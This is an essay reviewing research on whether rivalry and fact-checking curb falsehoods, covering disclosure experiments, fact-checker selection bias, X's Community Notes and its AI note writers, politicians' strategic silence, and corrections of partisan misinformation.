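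With those payoffs alone, theory predicts no trade, because sellers can lie without penalty and buyers can't check what they say. The experimenters therefore added monetary penalties to stand in for feelings. Some sellers lost money for lying or for misleading a buyer, and misled buyers lost money to represent their disappointment. With one seller, these penalties reduced lying and increased trade without making either side worse off.

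Adding a second seller undid the improvement. Buyers tended to choose whoever claimed to have a high-quality item, so an honest seller with a low-quality one risked losing the sale. Sellers lied more when they saw other sellers lying more. Buyers didn't account for the extra dishonesty, and buyers and sellers both earned less than they had with a single seller.

Sheth's senders faced similar pressure to win over a receiver who could choose someone else. That pressure made them disclose more when they couldn't lie, but it made sellers lie more in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, which allowed false claims. Whether competition for an audience improves honesty therefore depends heavily on whether the audience can trust the claims that attract it.

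Experiments in which lying carries no penalty have given mixed results, according to a review of earlier work by Albertazzi and colleagues. In 2015, Lai and colleagues found that two advisers conveyed more information than one when the question had more than one dimension. A second adviser can help in this case because each may share the decision-maker's interests on a different part of the question. For example, one might be trustworthy about a project's cost and the other about its safety. In 2019, Battaglini and colleagues found that a second adviser didn't improve decisions when the question had only one dimension, and Minozzi and Woon found the same that year. According to Wu and Ye, Battaglini and colleagues' explanation was that the extra information tended to confuse the decision-maker.

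But opposition on a single dimension sometimes works. In an earlier experiment, in 2016, Minozzi and Woon had two senders report at the same time, and each sender's exact preferences were hidden from the other sender and the receiver. The outcome was close to full disclosure.

Some experiments have also penalized lying, as the law does. In 2000, Block and colleagues compared adversarial procedure with inquisitorial procedure, in which the court leads the inquiry, using two parties who were not equally informed. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, auditors enforced a rule against perjury, and a party that embellished or falsified information could lose its whole potential payoff. In experiments published in 2008 and 2009, Boudreau and McCubbins instead deducted a fixed sum from a competing speaker's earnings for each false statement.

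These penalties discourage different lies. A fixed fine is the same for a large lie as for a small one, so it does most to discourage small lies. The charge in Trento rose with the size of the lie, so the charge for a small lie was low, and a small lie could be enough when the true number was close to zero. Losing everything should deter almost any lie, provided that someone detects it.

In all these designs, an experimenter or auditor with access to the truth imposes the punishment, so the rival doesn't have to catch the lie or persuade anyone that it is one. The experiments therefore test rivalry when lying already carries a risk of punishment. In many real disputes, the opponent has to create that risk by finding the evidence and getting an audience to accept it.

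### Whether the audience stays alert

Even when rivals disclose more, an audience can lose the benefit by becoming less skeptical. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025), buyers bid based on what sellers chose to report. Sellers reported selectively, and buyers only partly allowed for this. With competition, sellers disclosed more, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled the gain. The experimenters found the same result when they repeated the experiment.

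Penczynski and colleagues found that merely describing the situation as competitive, when it could equally be described as a monopoly, was enough to cause the change in buyers' behavior. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers take more risks when cars become safer. Buyers seemed to assume that competition protected them, so they were less careful. This gives firms a reason to appear to have strong rivals even when they don't.

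Agranov and colleagues similarly suggest that their buyers were credulous because many people believe competition between sellers is good for customers. They also point to the feedback buyers received, because beliefs changed more slowly in the competitive market. But in a 2018 study by Casella and colleagues, competing senders inflated their messages and receivers mostly discounted them. Those messages were about what the senders would do, whereas the messages in Agranov and colleagues' study were about the quality of something the sellers already had.

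Competition can also make an audience more demanding. In *Reducing misinformation on social media*, Rentschler and Samad (2026) had 201 students at Utah State University play the parts of media firms and readers. A sender chose a message's accuracy, the probability that it would be true, from 50% to 100%. An accuracy of 50% was free, 75% cost $2.50 and 100% cost $10. The receiver saw the message and its accuracy and could affirm it, which stood for sharing a news story. The receiver gained $10 for affirming a true message and lost $10 for affirming a false one. The sender earned $10 for any message the receiver affirmed.

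In Rentschler and Samad's experiment, the average accuracy of messages was 74.3% with a single sender and 81.1% with two senders, of whom the receiver could affirm only one. With two senders, receivers were also less likely to affirm a message of any given accuracy. Penczynski and colleagues found the reverse. The most likely reason for the difference is that Rentschler and Samad displayed the accuracy on the screen, so receivers could compare two percentages without having to work out what a seller's silence meant.

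But these receivers were about equally selective whether the two messages agreed or disagreed. If two independent messages are each 80% accurate, they have about a 94% chance of being right when they agree, but each has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. A careful receiver would therefore treat the two cases very differently, as the decision-makers in Trento did. Having a choice seems to have raised receivers' standards without making them better at combining evidence.

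Rentschler and Samad also tested fact-checking. A filter had a 25% chance of checking each message and deleted it if it was false, and the sender then had to pay for another attempt. Senders' accuracy averaged 75.4%, which was not significantly higher than without fact-checking. The share of affirmed messages that were false still fell from 24.8% to 18.5%, because the filter removed some false messages. Competition alone reduced the share to 17.6%, and the two measures together reduced it to 15.7%, which was not significantly better than either alone.

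The evidence is less clear on whether fact-checking weakens the effect of competition. Average accuracy was 78.7% with both competition and fact-checking, compared with 81.1% with competition alone. Theory predicts such a drop, because receivers who know about the fact-checking filter should accept lower accuracy from senders. But Rentschler and Samad report two conflicting p-values for this comparison, 0.012 and 0.189, and receivers didn't lower their standards when there was a filter.

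Buyers can also adjust well to some changes in a market. A related disclosure experiment by Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025), made buyers unsure how much verifiable information was available. This could have given silent sellers an excuse, as it does in theory when some sellers have no evidence. But buyers coped quite well and, if anything, became more sceptical.

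## Whose false claims get checked, and by whom?

Rentschler and Samad's fact-checking filter picked messages at random, but in politics people choose what to check. Some are professional fact-checkers who promise to be neutral, and others are ordinary social media users, many of whom take sides. None has time to check more than a fraction of what politicians say, so a false claim can go uncorrected because nobody picked it.

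Asymmetric fact-checking means checking one side's claims more often than the other's, whatever the reason. The checker may favour one side, or one side may make more false claims or get more attention. These explanations are hard to tell apart because checkers publish only the claims they picked.

### Professional fact-checkers

In France, which claims fact-checkers check depends on the outlet they work with. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) covers the articles that the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers published up to July 2021. All six commit to non-partisanship, but each has ties to a media outlet. They were less likely to check people and organisations on their outlet's side of politics. When they did, they more often picked statements they then judged correct. Fact-checkers with connections to the government also checked the governing party less often. These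 differences grew before elections, and Louis-Sidois found similar results for US fact-checkers.

The six fact-checkers had the same politicians to choose from, so the differences between them can't be just the result of one side lying more. But the comparison doesn't show which of the six, if any, picked fairly.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, found a different pattern in the US Congress. They counted how often PolitiFact, the largest US fact-checking organisation, checked each member from 2018 to 2021. Most members received no checks, while 20% of them received 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders was checked more often than all the members from 22 states combined. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, after allowing for differences such as media coverage and the quality of the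 websites they linked to.

Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, a small difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer checks for Republicans to 0.16 more. Since the average member received only 0.38 checks a year, the data don't rule out a moderate gap.

The French and American findings can both be right. Greene and colleagues counted checks but didn't examine which statements PolitiFact chose or how it rated them. A fact-checker could check each party 100 times and still pick one party's blunders and the other's soundest claims. The verdicts are probably less open to bias than the choice of claims, since earlier studies mostly found that fact-checkers agree when they assess the same claim.

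Many of the false claims that fact-checkers pick are about a politician's opponents. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked since 2008. Statements rated false were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats than those rated true, and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These figures don't show who made the statements.

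### Inferring bias from the record

In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) ask what a fact-checker's record can reveal about its motives. From January 2009 to January 2013, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. If "half true" counts as false, it rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones false. Defenders of fact-checking conclude that Republicans say more false things, and critics conclude that PolitiFact is biased. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois argue that neither conclusion follows from these numbers alone, because politicians adjust to whoever is checking them.

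In their model, two politicians compete for votes on an issue where at least one of them has a true fact to offer. A politician who has none can admit it and lose, or invent one. If both report a fact, the fact-checker examines one of the two claims and tells voters whether it is true. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and suffers a "shame cost", which stands for lasting damage to their reputation.

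In a hypothetical set of 100 issues, only the Democrat has a true fact on 40, only the Republican has one on 30, and both have one on the other 30. The checker is neutral and wants only to catch as many lies as possible. If both politicians invented a fact whenever they lacked one, the Republican's facts would be false more often, so the checker would always examine his. The Republican would expect this, so he would stop inventing facts. The checker would then gain nothing by examining him and would turn to the Democrat, which would let the Republican start inventing facts again.

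This stabilizes only when both politicians' reported facts are equally likely to be false. With these numbers, the Democrat invents a fact on all 30 issues where she lacks one, and the Republican does so on 30 of his 40. Each then reports a fact on 90 issues, and a third of those facts are false. If shame matters a tenth as much as winning, the checker examines the Republican 71% of the time, which is just enough to keep him from inventing a fact every time he lacks one. A neutral checker may therefore check one side more often, but shouldn't find a larger share of that side's facts to be false.

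PolitiFact did find a larger share of false claims among Republicans, and two opposite biases could explain it. The checker may care slightly more about catching Democrats, perhaps because its readers lean left and mostly hear Democratic claims. It would then check only the Democrat if both politicians' facts were equally likely to be false, so in equilibrium the Republican's facts are false more often.

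Alternatively, the checker may be a Democratic partisan who likes both catching Republican lies and confirming Democratic truths. Checks that confirm the Democrat's facts leave fewer for the Republican's claims, so the Republican can invent more facts.

| What the checker wants | Checks that go to the Republican | False share, Republican | False share, Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch any lie | 71% | 33% | 33% |
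| To catch any lie, with Democratic lies worth 20% more | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| To catch Republican lies and confirm Democratic truths (worth 55% as much) | 69% | 38% | 31% |

The two biased checkers favour different parties, but their records are the same to the nearest percentage point. Other evidence might distinguish them. The milder bias produces this pattern only if Republicans more often lack a true fact, while the partisan bias can produce it whether or not they do. A strong bias toward Republicans can't produce it.

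The argument that a neutral checker should find equal shares of false claims assumes that all of a politician's claims look equally doubtful, but some look much more doubtful than others. Suppose a checker examines every claim that is at least 50% likely to be false. One party makes ten claims that are 90% likely to be false and ten that are 50% likely, while the other makes only ten claims that meet this threshold, all 50% likely. The checker will examine 20 claims from the first party and find about 70% of them false, compared with ten claims and about 50% for the second. That looks much like PolitiFact's record, even though the checker held both parties to the same standard.

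Andreottola and Louis-Sidois rule out this possibility by assuming that the claims checkers pick from one side are no more likely to be false than those they pick from the other. They say that picking claims unevenly in this way would violate fact-checkers' guidelines. But a checker who applies the same threshold to everyone seems neutral in the ordinary sense. The example does require politicians to keep making claims that a checker will probably catch, whereas in the model the threat of exposure discourages them from doing so.

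The checker in the model also moves freely toward whichever side lies more. Greene and colleagues report that PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, says it chooses claims by news judgment and aims for balance between the parties. A checker who keeps to a balance won't shift toward the side with more falsehoods, so the shares can stay unequal. The parties also made different news in these years, since Republicans had a contested presidential primary in 2012 and Democrats did not.

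Voters don't necessarily benefit from even-handed checking. In the model, they do best when the checker focuses on the politician who more often lacks a true fact, and examines him just often enough to deter him from inventing one. In the example, this means examining the Republican 83% of the time and finding nothing false. A checker who is rewarded only for catching lies has no reason to keep examining a politician who never lies.

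### How Community Notes works

X, formerly Twitter, leaves much of the checking to its users. In Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in 2021, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

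The algorithm predicts each rating by adding an overall baseline, the note's general helpfulness, the rater's leniency, and the note's political leaning multiplied by the rater's. It estimates all of these from the ratings alone. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the estimated leanings matched the main political divide in all 13 countries studied.

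Suppose 90 right-leaning and 10 left-leaning contributors rate two notes on a Democrat's post. Everyone on the right finds note A helpful and nobody on the left does, so it gets 90% approval overall. Note B gets 80% approval from each group. Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm adjusts for the political split and scores it at roughly the midpoint between the two groups' approval rates, 50%, so note B ranks higher.

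The decision-makers in Trento relied on the same clue when they trusted opposed senders who agreed. X shows no note when the two sides contradict each other.

The notes that pass this test are usually accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But few notes pass. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all the notes written by March 2025 and found that X had shown only 12% of those calling a post misleading. Raters had agreed that another 3% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85% had no verdict. Some of these had too few ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the system blocks others because their early ratings split sharply along ideological lines.

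Notes also tend to appear late. In early 2025, half of the notes that X showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. *Needs More Ratings* cites earlier estimates that about 80% of a post's engagement happened before a note appeared.

The need for agreement leaves the most divisive posts with the fewest notes, since an accurate note can fail simply because one side dislikes it. Around the 2024 US presidential election, contributors agreed on 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction around elections in Britain, France and Germany. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation succeeded. Some of the rejected election notes may have been poor, so these figures don't show how many accurate corrections X withheld.

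### What partisans contribute

In a 2022 study of Birdwatch, Allen, Martel and Rand found that users were more likely to flag posts from the other party and to rate notes by their own side as helpful. They also asked professional fact-checkers to assess 57 of the flagged posts. According to MIT Sloan, at least one fact-checker considered the post misleading in 86% of cases. Requiring only one to agree is a fairly lenient test, but the result suggests that partisans were not just flagging whatever they disliked.

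Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that a wish for accuracy leads people to flag false posts from either side, while a wish to hurt opponents leads them to flag the other side's posts, true or false. Both motives lead people to flag an opponent's false posts, so those posts should attract the most flags.

Researchers showed 2,380 Americans a feed of true, false and non-political headlines and asked them to flag anything false and explain why. More politically motivated participants flagged more headlines and aimed more of their flags at the other side, but they were at least as good as less motivated participants at telling true from false. In data from Community Notes, more politically motivated users were also more active.

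Partisanship therefore gives volunteers a reason to check claims. It can also produce broad coverage if both parties take part, since each side's falsehoods then have hostile readers. But a falsehood that suits both parties, or that circulates only among people who like it, may have no reader who wants to challenge it.

Voluntary effort is also uneven. By March 2025, 1% of the contributors allowed to write notes had written 31% of the notes, and posts from 1,000 accounts had attracted 36% of all proposed notes. Famous people attract the volunteers' attention, much as they attract PolitiFact's. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority also supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is more polarized than other contributors.

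A Community Note needs support from both sides to be published. In simulations with X's algorithm, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. A group that can't get its own notes published may still be able to block its opponents'.

Opponents can also work together on a note before anyone rates it. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues had 432 people write notes alone and then revise them in pairs. Experts rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 on average and the joint notes 3.4, although some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. On Republican posts, mixed pairs improved their notes more than pairs of Republicans did. But the average improvement fell from 0.76 points to 0.16 when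 the researchers told partners each other's party.

### Why Republicans receive more notes

Community Notes offers another way to compare the parties, because users rather than professional fact-checkers decide which posts are misleading. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They found that 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones received notes that raters across the political divide found helpful. Republicans were not meaningfully over-represented among X users, so the gap isn't explained by a larger number of Republican users.

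PolitiFact's older record implies roughly 1,520 false Republican statements and 670 false Democratic ones, which is almost the same ratio, at about 2.3 to 1. The match is partly luck, since the two records cover different years and speakers.

The gap on X arose in two roughly equal steps. According to *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, 60% of proposed notes were on Republican posts, 1.5 times as many as on Democratic posts. Raters then found 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts, again about 1.5 times the rate. Biased contributors alone could produce the first difference, but the second required agreement from people who usually rate notes differently.

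Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content and that political bias can't explain the gap. The need for agreement makes their finding more convincing than a count by a single fact-checker. The finding also suggests that a platform could sanction one party more often without favouring the other.

Alternatively, selection may still account for some of the gap. Contributors choose which posts to examine, and X publishes nothing about their demographics or politics. Even when the algorithm finds agreement among them, the wider public may not agree. If most contributors leaned one way, they could also write more and better notes on the posts that side objects to.

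Deleted posts can distort such comparisons too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found more successful notes on right-leaning posts, but they could study only posts that were still online. A third of the posts with a successful note had disappeared, compared with 15% of other posts that had a proposed note. If left-leaning users delete posts with successful notes more readily, their side will look more accurate than it was.

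A real difference between the parties seems the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap, since the gap appears even after the test of agreement. The size of that difference is much less certain, because nobody has checked a random sample of each party's posts.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. People still rate the notes and decide which ones X shows. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86% a year later. The largest system, the Community Writer, comes from the Community Notes team itself. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Among posts with a successful note, 42% had notes only from AI systems and 30% had notes only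 from people.

Raters can also prefer AI notes to human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative, but were also more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

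X showed 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Timing may explain the gap, because the system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes received fewer ratings. Among raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones, but the difference in how many would have appeared was not statistically significant.

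An AI writer can do the checking that once depended on partisan motivation, but users still influence what it checks. The Community Writer finds posts through users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as users asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. It then predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, and in the largest feed it discards 83% of posts at this stage. Later it deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail.

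This saves raters' time, and the Community Writer produced 52% of successful notes with only 22% of all ratings. But a system that selects for likely agreement tends to pass over claims that divide the parties. It can greatly increase the number of corrections while leaving many of the most contested falsehoods uncorrected.

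## When does a rival stay silent?

X's Community Writer skips posts when it predicts that raters will disagree about a note. Politicians also leave false claims unanswered, even damaging ones they could disprove. This is strategic silence, choosing not to disclose or rebut something because speaking would do the speaker more harm than good. In the theory of unravelling, buyers notice a seller's silence and draw conclusions from it. But when a politician ignores a rumour, voters who haven't heard it can't notice the silence or draw conclusions from it.

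Campaigns rarely explain why they ignored a claim. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of whether speaking has a particular drawback, and these studies can't show how often that drawback keeps politicians quiet.

### Spreading the falsehood

A rebuttal can reach people who had never heard the claim, and some of them may believe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 voters in 100 believe a falsehood. A rebuttal corrects half of them but tells 40 others about the claim, and a tenth of those come to believe it. The rebuttal removes 10 believers and creates 4, so the rival does better to speak. If only 8 voters believed the falsehood and the rebuttal told 60 others, the same rates would remove 4 believers and create 6, and the rival would do better to stay silent.

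At these rates, a rebuttal helps only if there is more than one believer for every five voters who first hear the rumour from the rebuttal. A politician should therefore answer a popular rumour and ignore an obscure one. *From Margins to Mainstream* (Yilma and Luther, 2025) gives health communicators similar advice. It describes how President Donald Trump briefly shared an AI-generated video about "medbeds", imaginary devices that supposedly cure all diseases. News organisations debunked the claim, but their coverage also introduced it to new audiences. The paper doesn't estimate how many of those people came to believe it.

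In the second example, silence is the better choice only if more than about 7% of the newly told voters come to believe the falsehood. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested for this effect in three experiments with 1,718 people. Some participants saw unfamiliar false claims only in corrections, which came from what the researchers described as an independent fact-checking group. A week later, participants answered questions that indirectly measured whether they believed the claims.

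In the first experiment, people who had seen only the corrections scored 5.40 on a scale from 0 to 10 measuring how far their reasoning was in line with the falsehoods, while people who had seen nothing scored 5.06. But the two groups gave almost identical answers when asked directly whether the claims were true, and the difference in reasoning disappeared in a larger second experiment (4.99 against 5.01). Together, the three experiments suggest that the illustration's one-in-ten rate is too pessimistic, at least for corrections from a neutral source.

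A political rival is not a neutral source. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found that corrections of new falsehoods generally do no harm, but the results were mixed when people had reason to distrust the correction. Their open-ended answers showed an increase in false belief, but their ratings did not. A city spokesperson's denial might backfire in this way if it looks self-serving, and a politician's rebuttal of an opponent usually looks self-serving.

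The form of a rebuttal can also matter. Vraga and Bode (2025), in *Correcting What's True*, advise against sharing a false story on social media in order to debunk it, because audiences assume anyone who shares a story endorses it.

Politicians may also stay silent because they overestimate the danger of rebutting a rumour. As recently as 2017, a Scholars Strategy Network brief warned that repeating a rumour to debunk it may reinforce it.

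### Talking about the opponent's best topic

A politician can win an argument about the facts and still gain no votes, because the argument draws attention to an issue that favours the opponent. *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) tested this during the 2017 French presidential campaign with 2,480 people in five regions where the far right was traditionally strong. One group read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. A second read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and a fourth read nothing.

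Le Pen's statements raised the share of people who intended to vote for her by 5 percentage points, whether or not the official figures followed. Yet most people who saw the figures learned them, and trusted them much more than Le Pen's numbers. Her statements also made people 13 points more likely to think that refugees came for economic reasons, but the figures reduced this effect to 7 points.

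Support for Le Pen didn't fall in the group that read only the accurate figures, even though voters who thought the refugee situation was worse than it was were more likely to support her. Among people in that group who had overestimated unemployment among migrants, her support rose by 5 points. Barrera and colleagues argue that even accurate information made immigration seem more important, which helped the candidate who campaigned on it. They add that Le Pen's own statements may also have helped her by making her seem less extreme than some voters expected.

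For a rival, the results are discouraging but don't show that a rebuttal loses votes. Among people who had already read Le Pen's statements, adding the figures made almost no difference to her support. The greater risk is raising immigration with voters who were thinking about something else. A rebuttal also takes up time the rival could spend on a more favourable topic.

### Weaknesses that both sides share

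If both candidates have exaggerated their records, each can expect retaliation for exposing the other. This could plausibly keep them silent, but there seems to be no direct evidence that it does. Such restraint would be hard to detect, since neither side would want to draw attention to it.

The closest evidence is about how both sides come to share a weakness. In an experiment reported in *Elections, Ability, and Candidate Honesty* (Woon and Kanthak, 2016), 120 people solved word puzzles and then stood for election as their group's representative. Each candidate could report the true number of puzzles solved, add three or six to it, or claim to have solved "a lot". Even when candidates earned no bonus for winning and everyone gained from electing the best solver, only about half told the truth. Candidates were more likely to exaggerate if they believed their opponent had. But nobody could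 check or challenge a claim, so the experiment couldn't test whether candidates would keep quiet about each other's exaggerations.

Rivals sometimes criticise a weakness they share. In 2024, for example, the Conservatives complained about Labour's costings despite criticism of their own £2,000 claim.

### Falsehoods that supporters believe

After Joe Biden won the November 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won. A month later, the Washington Post asked all 249 Republicans in Congress who had won. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Just 25 congressional Republicans acknowledge Joe Biden's election win* (2020), 25 named Biden, two named Trump and 222 wouldn't say. Trump then asked for a list of the "RINOs", or Republicans in name only, who had acknowledged Biden's victory. By then there were 27, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Demands Names of 27 Congressional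 Republicans Who Acknowledged Biden's Victory* (2020).

Many of these politicians' voters believed Trump. In a survey reported in MPR News' *Poll* (2020), 61% of Americans trusted the election results, but only 24% of Republicans did.

A correction of Trump was likely to be more persuasive from a Republican than from a Democrat, because the Republican would be speaking against their party's interest. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) found that corrections of this kind increased confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. Most Republicans in Congress stayed silent, and so withheld a correction that their voters might have accepted.

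The 2022 elections for the House of Representatives suggest that contradicting Trump carried a risk. Republican members who had sided with him in three important votes in early 2021 were less likely to lose a primary, the contest in which a party chooses its candidate, according to *House Republicans were rewarded for supporting Donald Trump's 'stop the steal' efforts* (Bartels and Carnes, 2023). They did no better or worse than other Republicans in contested general elections.

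*Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2023) found a clearer trade-off in statewide races, such as those for governor and senator. Candidates who denied the 2020 result received about 2 percentage points more of the vote than other Republicans in primaries, but about 2.3 points less in general elections. A candidate may prefer to say nothing if they expect to lose primary voters by contradicting a falsehood and general-election voters by repeating it. Neither study measured the effect of silence, though, and candidates who supported Trump may have differed from the rest in other ways.

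### Leaving the work to someone else

When several candidates would benefit from exposing the same opponent, each may prefer to leave it to another. An attack takes effort and can make the attacker look hostile, while the other candidates can gain votes from it without attacking.

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) measured the effect of attacking a rival in the 2015 election for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy. The incumbent faced two main challengers. Volunteers for one challenger took a positive message to a third of the town's 55 precincts and a message attacking the incumbent to another third. They took neither message to the rest. The attack raised the other challenger's share of the vote by 3.7 percentage points, although that candidate had no part in it.

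In a follow-up experiment with fictional candidates, one candidate attacked the incumbent, and a third who stayed out of it gained 17.1 points. The attack did little harm to the incumbent, but the attacker lost support and seemed less cooperative and more extreme. Candidates in crowded races therefore have a reason not to attack. Galasso and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, who found fewer negative advertisements in US primaries with many candidates than in those with two.

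This evidence is about attacks in general, and voters may be more forgiving of a candidate who proves that an opponent said something false. Still, the logic matches Kartik and colleagues' result that when producing evidence takes effort, each party may leave it to the other.

Even in a two-way contest, a candidate can give journalists evidence against a rival and let them publish it. In 1982 Bruce Caputo abandoned his campaign against Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan after the press exposed Caputo's false claim to have been an army lieutenant. Woon and Kanthak note that the tip came from Moynihan's campaign manager.

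### What the accused do next

Before speaking, a rival also has to consider how the accused will respond. The accused may call a true story fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this tactic in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing, then saw a response the researchers had written. Some responses dismissed the story as fake, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents.

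The two versions raised support for the politician against written reports by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who called the story fake. Support rose even among members of the other party.

Calling the story fake also earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. But it didn't do significantly better than a plain denial, so the benefit may come mostly from denying the story rather than from calling it fake news.

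The tactic mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video. Calling the video a deepfake raised support in only one of four tests, perhaps because people could see the evidence for themselves. But the last experiment was in November 2022, and Schiff and colleagues note that tools for making fakes have since become widely available. Real videos may be easier to dismiss now.

In these experiments, nobody answered the politician's false denial, but a real accuser could reply with more evidence. Still, a rival who has only a written account of a scandal should expect a denial to win back some support, which makes exposing the scandal less attractive.

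Exposure can also change what politicians say afterwards. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, studied this with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made a false statement the week before, then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. No politician was picked twice, so ten received a fact-check and 45 did not.

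Being fact-checked reduced a politician's false statements by an estimated 0.38 a week, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. That is more than half of the ten politicians' starting average of 0.67 a week. The effect lasted up to eight weeks.

Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because a politician picked just after making a false statement may have had an unusually bad week. Politicians who were eligible but not picked also made fewer false statements afterwards, though their decline was less than half as large on average. Mattozzi and colleagues allowed for this by comparing politicians who were eligible in the same week, and still found a drop of about 0.27.

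The politicians said less instead of replacing their false statements with true ones. The estimated change in true statements was close to zero, although with only ten fact-checked politicians the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Their statements of all kinds fell by about 6.5 a week from an average of 52, though this estimate is less certain. A larger share of their statements was impossible to check, which Mattozzi and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid scrutiny. But the number of uncheckable statements probably fell too, since the politicians had made fewer than two checkable ones a week to begin with, too few to account for the whole drop.

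If the false statements had been honest mistakes, politicians might have responded by checking their facts and making more true statements. Mattozzi and colleagues think it more likely that each further exposure does more damage than the last, perhaps because voters lose patience or because it hurts a politician's chances of promotion. They note that politicians who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the others, but only two of the ten had received one.

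The fact-checks had no detectable effect on colleagues in the same party or parliamentary committee. The general risk of a fact-check may still deter politicians, but this comparison can't rule that in or out because all 55 politicians faced that risk throughout.

Scrutiny can therefore reduce checkable lies without adding true statements. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the average fact-checked politician went from making about 1.7 checkable statements a week, 39% of them false, to about 1.3, 22% of them false. Their record would look much more honest, but voters would hear no more true statements.

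Mattozzi and colleagues argue that voters are probably still better off if uncheckable statements are less persuasive than checkable ones, but that politicians who make fewer checkable statements are harder to hold to account. If voters treated vagueness as a bad sign, politicians would gain less from it. But in Jin and colleagues' laboratory experiment, receivers were too trusting even when senders said nothing.

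## Do partisans accept corrections from the other side?

A politician who exposes a rival's falsehood often has to convince people who like the rival. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already accepts a falsehood may not be open to any reply. For several years, research on political corrections suggested that telling people the facts could even strengthen their false beliefs, but larger experiments have since found that this rarely happens. Correction uptake, meaning how much an audience changes its beliefs after a correction, is usually modest, but it occurs even among partisans.

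### The backfire effect

The pessimistic view comes mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article in which President George W. Bush, discussing the Iraq war, spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described an official report finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them.

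Among conservatives who read no correction, 32% agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Among those who read the correction, 64% agreed. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a "backfire effect". They suggested that people think up arguments against unwelcome information and can end up with more reasons for their old view than they had before.

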